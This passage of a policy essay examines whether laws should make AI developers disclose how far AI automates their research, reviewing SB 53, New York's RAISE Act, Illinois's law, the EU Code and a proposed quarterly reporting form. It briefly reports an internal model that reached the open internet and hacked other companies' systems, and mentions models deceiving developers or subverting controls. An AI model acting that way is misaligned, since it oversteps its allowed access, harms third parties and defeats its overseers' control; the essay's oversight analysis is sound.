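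These omissions persisted, so investors evidently tolerated them, even though the missing figure had a standard definition and companies had auditors. Automation data has neither a standard definition nor auditors. Researchers could also use patents to discover which companies had left something out, but no comparable public record shows how much of its research an AI developer has automated. Unless evaluators such as METR gain access to more companies, outsiders will have trouble telling when a company that reports nothing has something to report.

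Some of the pressure on AI companies comes from governments, so market pressure won't necessarily be the cause of future disclosures. In the early 1990s, for example, US companies disclosed more about their environmental liabilities when the SEC threatened to act, but still not enough, and additional rules followed in 1996 (Suijs et al., 2019).

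## Whether the law should require the figures

Governments can also require disclosure by law. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes the largest AI developers report on the risks of models they use internally, and the European Union has its own rules. None of them requires a company to report how much of its research AI does.

### What the rules ask for now

California's SB 53 came first. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, to take effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

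California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, including the risk from using its own models internally. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that internal risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know.

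Automation data is most likely to appear in those summaries, because a company can hardly assess the dangers of using its models internally without considering what they do there. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A model has to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A company could therefore describe how it contains its agents without mentioning that they lead a quarter of its research. The summaries are secret, so outsiders can't find out whether any company has included such a figure.

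New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's law closely, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York amended its act in March 2026 to align it with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's law, signed in July, adds a yearly independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits and the duty to publish a framework don't start until 2028.

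New York gives its regulator more power than California does. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to receive the internal-use summaries. A developer needs the office's agreement to report on a schedule other than every three months, and the office may pass the summaries to other government bodies. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department also has broad power to make rules. The department might use that power to require summaries to include specific automation figures, although a company could object in court that the act concerns catastrophic risk and not the speed of research.

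All three laws let companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. Companies therefore have to disclose when they remove required material, but not when they leave out a figure the law doesn't require.

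Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. An incident counts if a stolen or uncontrolled model causes death or injury, if a catastrophic risk comes about, or if a model deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In a 2026 report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, concluded that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose that a model in internal use had reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. That incident isn't known to have injured anyone or caused anything near $1 billion in damage. Someone might argue that it met the test for deception, but the company would be the first to judge whether the risk had increased enough.

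The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may be more useful. It could apply to a statement like the one in Anthropic's August risk report, which said that AI had not yet doubled the company's research speed but left out the company's private view that it might have. Anthropic would have a good defence, because the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and the sentence gave the company's central estimate. The penalties are also small for Anthropic, whose third-quarter revenue averaged about $1 million every eight minutes. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and Illinois up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

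Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories report on their riskiest models to the European Commission's AI Office. They also publish summaries where needed to deal with the risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information from them. Toner and colleagues found that neither the code nor SB 53 did much to reveal indicators of research automation. They add that the AI Act may not cover models used only internally and outside the EU, which could leave out much of the research that matters most.

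The table shows how far the rules reach. The three state laws share a column because they treat these metrics alike.

| Automation metric | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code or research done by AI | Not required | Not required |
| How often people correct agents | Not required | Not required |
| Headcount and compute by activity | Not required | Not required, apart from a model's total training compute |
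| Uplift and acceleration | To the state, if part of an assessment of internal risk | To the AI Office, if part of a model's risk assessment |
| What agents may do without approval | To the public, if the framework describes it | To the AI Office, if the framework describes it |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Public summary when a model is released | Reports to the AI Office |
| Attempts to subvert controls | To the state, if serious enough | To the AI Office, if a serious incident |

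Federal law adds very little. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it creates no legal duty to report. The Institute for Progress reviewed three bills that would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require periodic confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act of May 2025 would protect staff who report dangers to public safety or national security.

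The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, comes closest to covering the automation of AI research. A company would have to report an internal model that had shown, without prompting, "the ability to materially accelerate or automate" advanced AI research. The government would then know that such a model existed, but a single report wouldn't show how much of the company's research the model was doing a year later.

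### Why a duty might work where a norm does not

A company that publishes alone helps its rivals and gets nothing in return. Suppose two equally advanced developers would each lose $10 million if the other saw their automation figures, and each gain $8 million from seeing the other's. Neither will publish first, because it would lose $10 million. If a law makes both publish, each loses only $2 million, and the public gets both sets of figures.

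The exchange is worse for a company that is well ahead. If its rival's figures are worth only $3 million to it, the law leaves it $7 million worse off, so we should expect the leader to object most. Companies outside the law's reach would benefit most, since a Chinese developer could read the American figures without publishing its own. Toner and colleagues suggest that the US and its allies consider using intelligence agencies to learn about automation at foreign companies, but that wouldn't make the exchange fair to the companies that have to report.

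The Institute for Progress thinks such concerns are manageable. Most frontier companies in the US and China probably already understand the industry's general technical metrics, so publishing them is unlikely to change who is ahead. The institute considers figures about a particular company's automation more sensitive, but thinks the public interest in them outweighs the commercial harm. It would make an exception for some details of new breakthroughs that foreign companies don't yet know about.

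A law could also stop companies from choosing what to measure and when. If every developer had to report how often people correct its agents, using the same definition and on the same dates, none could publish the figure for a good quarter and leave out a bad one. The definition would have to be strict, because some US companies have failed to report research spending even when accounting rules required it.

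Legislatures may also have reason to act early. Sarma and colleagues argue that if AI systems start to improve themselves, capability gains could arrive faster than institutions can absorb them. A legislature that waits for proof of a rapid acceleration may then spend a year writing a law to require the figures, and miss the period it wanted to measure. Even after a law is signed, it can take time to come into force. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it took more than a year to take effect. Starting early also gives regulators a baseline, which they need to tell how unusual the figures are during an acceleration.

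Some people want companies to publish the figures but don't want the law to require it. The Institute for Progress would like companies to disclose dozens of things, including how often people review AI's work, how compute is divided, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. But it recommends legal duties only for risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the documents that describe how a model should behave. For the rest, it wants employees and industry bodies to revive the openness of 2020, when OpenAI published details of how it had built GPT-3.

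The think tank's general criteria suggest why. It wants to avoid penalising cautious companies or creating a regulator open to misuse. Those are sensible worries about letting an agency stop research, but requiring companies to report five numbers would give it much less power. Voluntary disclosure also has a poor record, since average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell in 2025 after rising the year before.

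### What a duty might spoil

The CSET workshop took place before governors had signed any of the three state laws, and its participants disagreed about how much disclosure should be compulsory. Some who had worked in government praised frontier companies' willingness to share information informally with agencies. Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal duties could make companies more careful, for example by giving their legal teams more say. An engineer who would have told an official over the phone that human review was falling behind might instead have to send a paragraph approved by a lawyer.

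Officials would lose something valuable if that happened, but the public would lose less, because it never hears the phone call. The warning rests on a few people's experience, and nobody has published evidence of how often these conversations concern research automation. A law could reduce the danger by forbidding the agency to fine a company over anything the company volunteers in good faith. Officials could also keep using the softer methods Toner and colleagues list, such as informal requests and invited testimony.

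A more serious problem is that the law might require the wrong figures. A legislature acting in 2024 would probably have chosen the share of code written by AI, because companies were already quoting it. At Anthropic, that share rose from low single digits to more than 80% in about fifteen months. It can now rise by less than 20 percentage points, however much more of the research AI takes over. Companies would have to keep reporting a figure that had nearly stopped rising, and might see no need to disclose anything else.

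A legislature could address this warning by stating what the public needs to know and letting an agency choose the metrics. SB 53 has a weak version of this. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers, but any change requires the Legislature to act. An agency with power to make rules, like New York's, could replace a metric faster. So the warning is a reason not to write metrics into a statute, but only a very weak argument against requiring companies to report.

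Companies also complain about the burden. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, made a related objection to the first version of the RAISE Act, which she said would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine reports. That objection applies less to a short list of defined figures, which is more specific than a duty to describe one's approach to risk. If the reporting took four full-time staff and cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.4% of revenue for the smallest company the state laws class as large. Anthropic's revenue in one quarter of 2026 was more than 8,000 times that $2 million.

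The burden on companies grows if every government designs its own form. All three state laws let regulators accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, although Illinois would also require that rule to include audits. The same arrangement for automation data would let a company fill in one form instead of several.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because an agency that holds sensitive data can leak it or be hacked. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents inside AI companies have insider-level access to the most sensitive code, data and models, and that someone who compromised an agent could subtly influence future systems. A list of what each agent may do without approval would show an attacker which agent to target. The government may need to know that the list is adequate, but that doesn't mean three state agencies should each keep a copy.

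### Between silence and full publication

Toner and colleagues suggest a two-tier system in which companies give detailed information to the government in confidence and a more general account to the public. They note that the US government might not need a new law to get the confidential information, since it could use existing powers such as the Defense Production Act. This design mainly addresses companies' fear that competitors will learn from their disclosures. It also discourages selective disclosure, because officials can compare the public account with the full one, as METR did with Anthropic's August report.

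Two tiers work only if someone in government can interpret the detail. Mogensen and Stockton compare an agency with this role to a central bank, which can compel banks to hand over confidential information so that it can judge risks to the whole financial system. The agency would need technical staff. The Institute for Progress previously proposed a staff of 184 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it wants Congress to give the center at least $84 million a year. Even with enough staff, people may not believe a warning based on secret evidence, as Cotra points out, so the public tier has to contain real figures and not just an official's assurance.

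Independent audits address selective disclosure more directly. Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. To protect secrets, the developer may insist that the auditor read sensitive material on the developer's premises, without taking notes or making copies. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

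That on-site arrangement would suit the list of agent permissions. But Illinois auditors will check whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, and neither has to cover automation metrics. They will have no reason to check a claim that AI leads 26% of research unless a law requires the figure or the company's framework relies on it. The company also chooses the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year.

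Embedded evaluators can notice things that no form covers. They ease companies' fear of helping competitors because they can see a method without passing it on, and they reduce selective disclosure because the company doesn't choose every document they read. A law could make their access permanent, so that a company couldn't send them away after an unwelcome report. The Institute for Progress proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation place its own staff inside the companies. Companies would find it harder to send away government employees than METR's, but a new administration could recall them.

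Whistleblower protection can help bring out figures that a company conceals, but not figures that nobody has calculated because of the expense. Most existing protections concern illegal conduct, as Toner and colleagues note, so they don't help someone who is worried about something legal. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

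However, SB 53's new protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It applies only when they report to certain authorities or to responsible people within the company, so it doesn't cover talking to a journalist. A member of a company's risk team might learn that its published intervention rate leaves out the hardest tasks. The new protection probably wouldn't cover her if she reported this, unless the omission hid a catastrophic danger or made a statement about such risks misleading. If the law required and defined the rate, leaving out those tasks would be a violation, and she could report it safely. Even a modest reporting duty would therefore make whistleblower protection more useful.

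A fixed calendar, such as the one Cotra proposes for benchmark scores, addresses selective disclosure by preventing companies from choosing when to publish. Delaying or pooling the figures addresses companies' fear of what competitors could learn from them, though pooling works poorly with so few companies. These methods are easier to enforce by law than by agreement, because one company can ruin a voluntary pool by leaving.

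Most of these designs would bring out figures that companies already have or could easily compile. Randomised trials would produce better ones. According to Mogensen and Stockton, Cotra wants companies to run such trials when they introduce new AI tools internally. A company could give a new model to half its research teams, chosen at random, and to the other half a month later. Comparing the two groups' work in that month would show more about uplift than an opinion poll, although teams share code and ideas, so the model would indirectly help those still waiting. Trials are the best way to reduce the uncertainty, but they are poorly suited to a legal requirement, because a company that didn't want to know the answer could easily design a trial too small to find it. A government might do better to pay for trials than to require them.

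### A quarterly form with five figures

Suppose a law required Larch, the fictional company whose agents write 90% of its code, to fill in a form every three months. The form below covers inputs, usage, outcomes and effects, so a company can't look good overall by doing well in just one of these areas.

| Metric | Auditor, on Larch's premises | Regulator, in confidence | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
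| Code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed | A sample of changes and their review records | Share for each team | Share for the whole company |
| Successful agent tasks that needed a human correction | Logs of sampled tasks | Rate for each type of task | One overall rate, for a constant mix of tasks |
| Research compute by activity | Cluster records | Exact percentages | Percentages to the nearest ten, a year later |
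| Acceleration | Scores and calculations | Range, baseline and method | Range and baseline |
| Attempts by agents to subvert controls | Full logs | A description of each | Number, by severity |

The first metric is Cotra's, and the table lists it for public release because rivals would learn little from it. The rate of correction needs more care. In the first quarter, Larch samples 2,000 successful tasks and finds that people corrected the agents in 600 of them, or 30%. The rate was 5% for the 1,000 data pipeline repairs, 70% for the 500 experiment designs and 40% for the 500 other tasks.

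In the second quarter, staff delegate more of the easy work, so the sample contains 1,500 repairs, 250 designs and 250 other tasks. The agents haven't improved at any of these, but the number of corrections falls to 350 and the overall rate to 17.5%. A reader would think that Larch had automated much more of its research, though the regulator can see from the breakdown that it hasn't. To avoid misleading the public, the form applies each quarter's rates to the first quarter's mix of tasks, which gives 30% again without revealing to rivals which tasks the agents are good at.

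Larch has to report acceleration as a range and say what it is comparing with. If its best estimate is 1.9 times but anything from 1.4 to 2.6 is plausible, it must publish the whole range, so that the public as well as the regulator knows its research might have doubled in speed.

Every box on the form must be filled in. If Larch hasn't measured something, it has to say so and explain why, and a false explanation would be a violation. Outsiders could then tell a company that doesn't have a figure from one that is hiding it. A small developer could honestly answer "not measured" for acceleration and still report the rest.

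Larch could still try to overstate how much of its code people review, for example by having engineers click "approve" on changes that only AI has read. If it did this with 10% of the changes it reports as human-reviewed, and its records showed which ones, an auditor who checked 50 at random would almost certainly find at least one (1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%). If it did this with 1%, the chance would be only about 40%. An audit of that size would catch large distortions and miss many small ones, which is good enough for a figure that outsiders should treat as approximate.

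The form is slow, however. If Larch has six weeks after each quarter to file it, outsiders won't learn about early January until mid-May. By then, a company improving its models at twice its old pace would have made about as much progress as it used to make in nine months. The law could therefore also require Larch to notify the regulator as soon as the top of its range passed an agreed level, similar to the 72-hour rule for incidents. That level would need its own fixed baseline, because a company free to choose the baseline could delay the notice by picking a period of faster progress.
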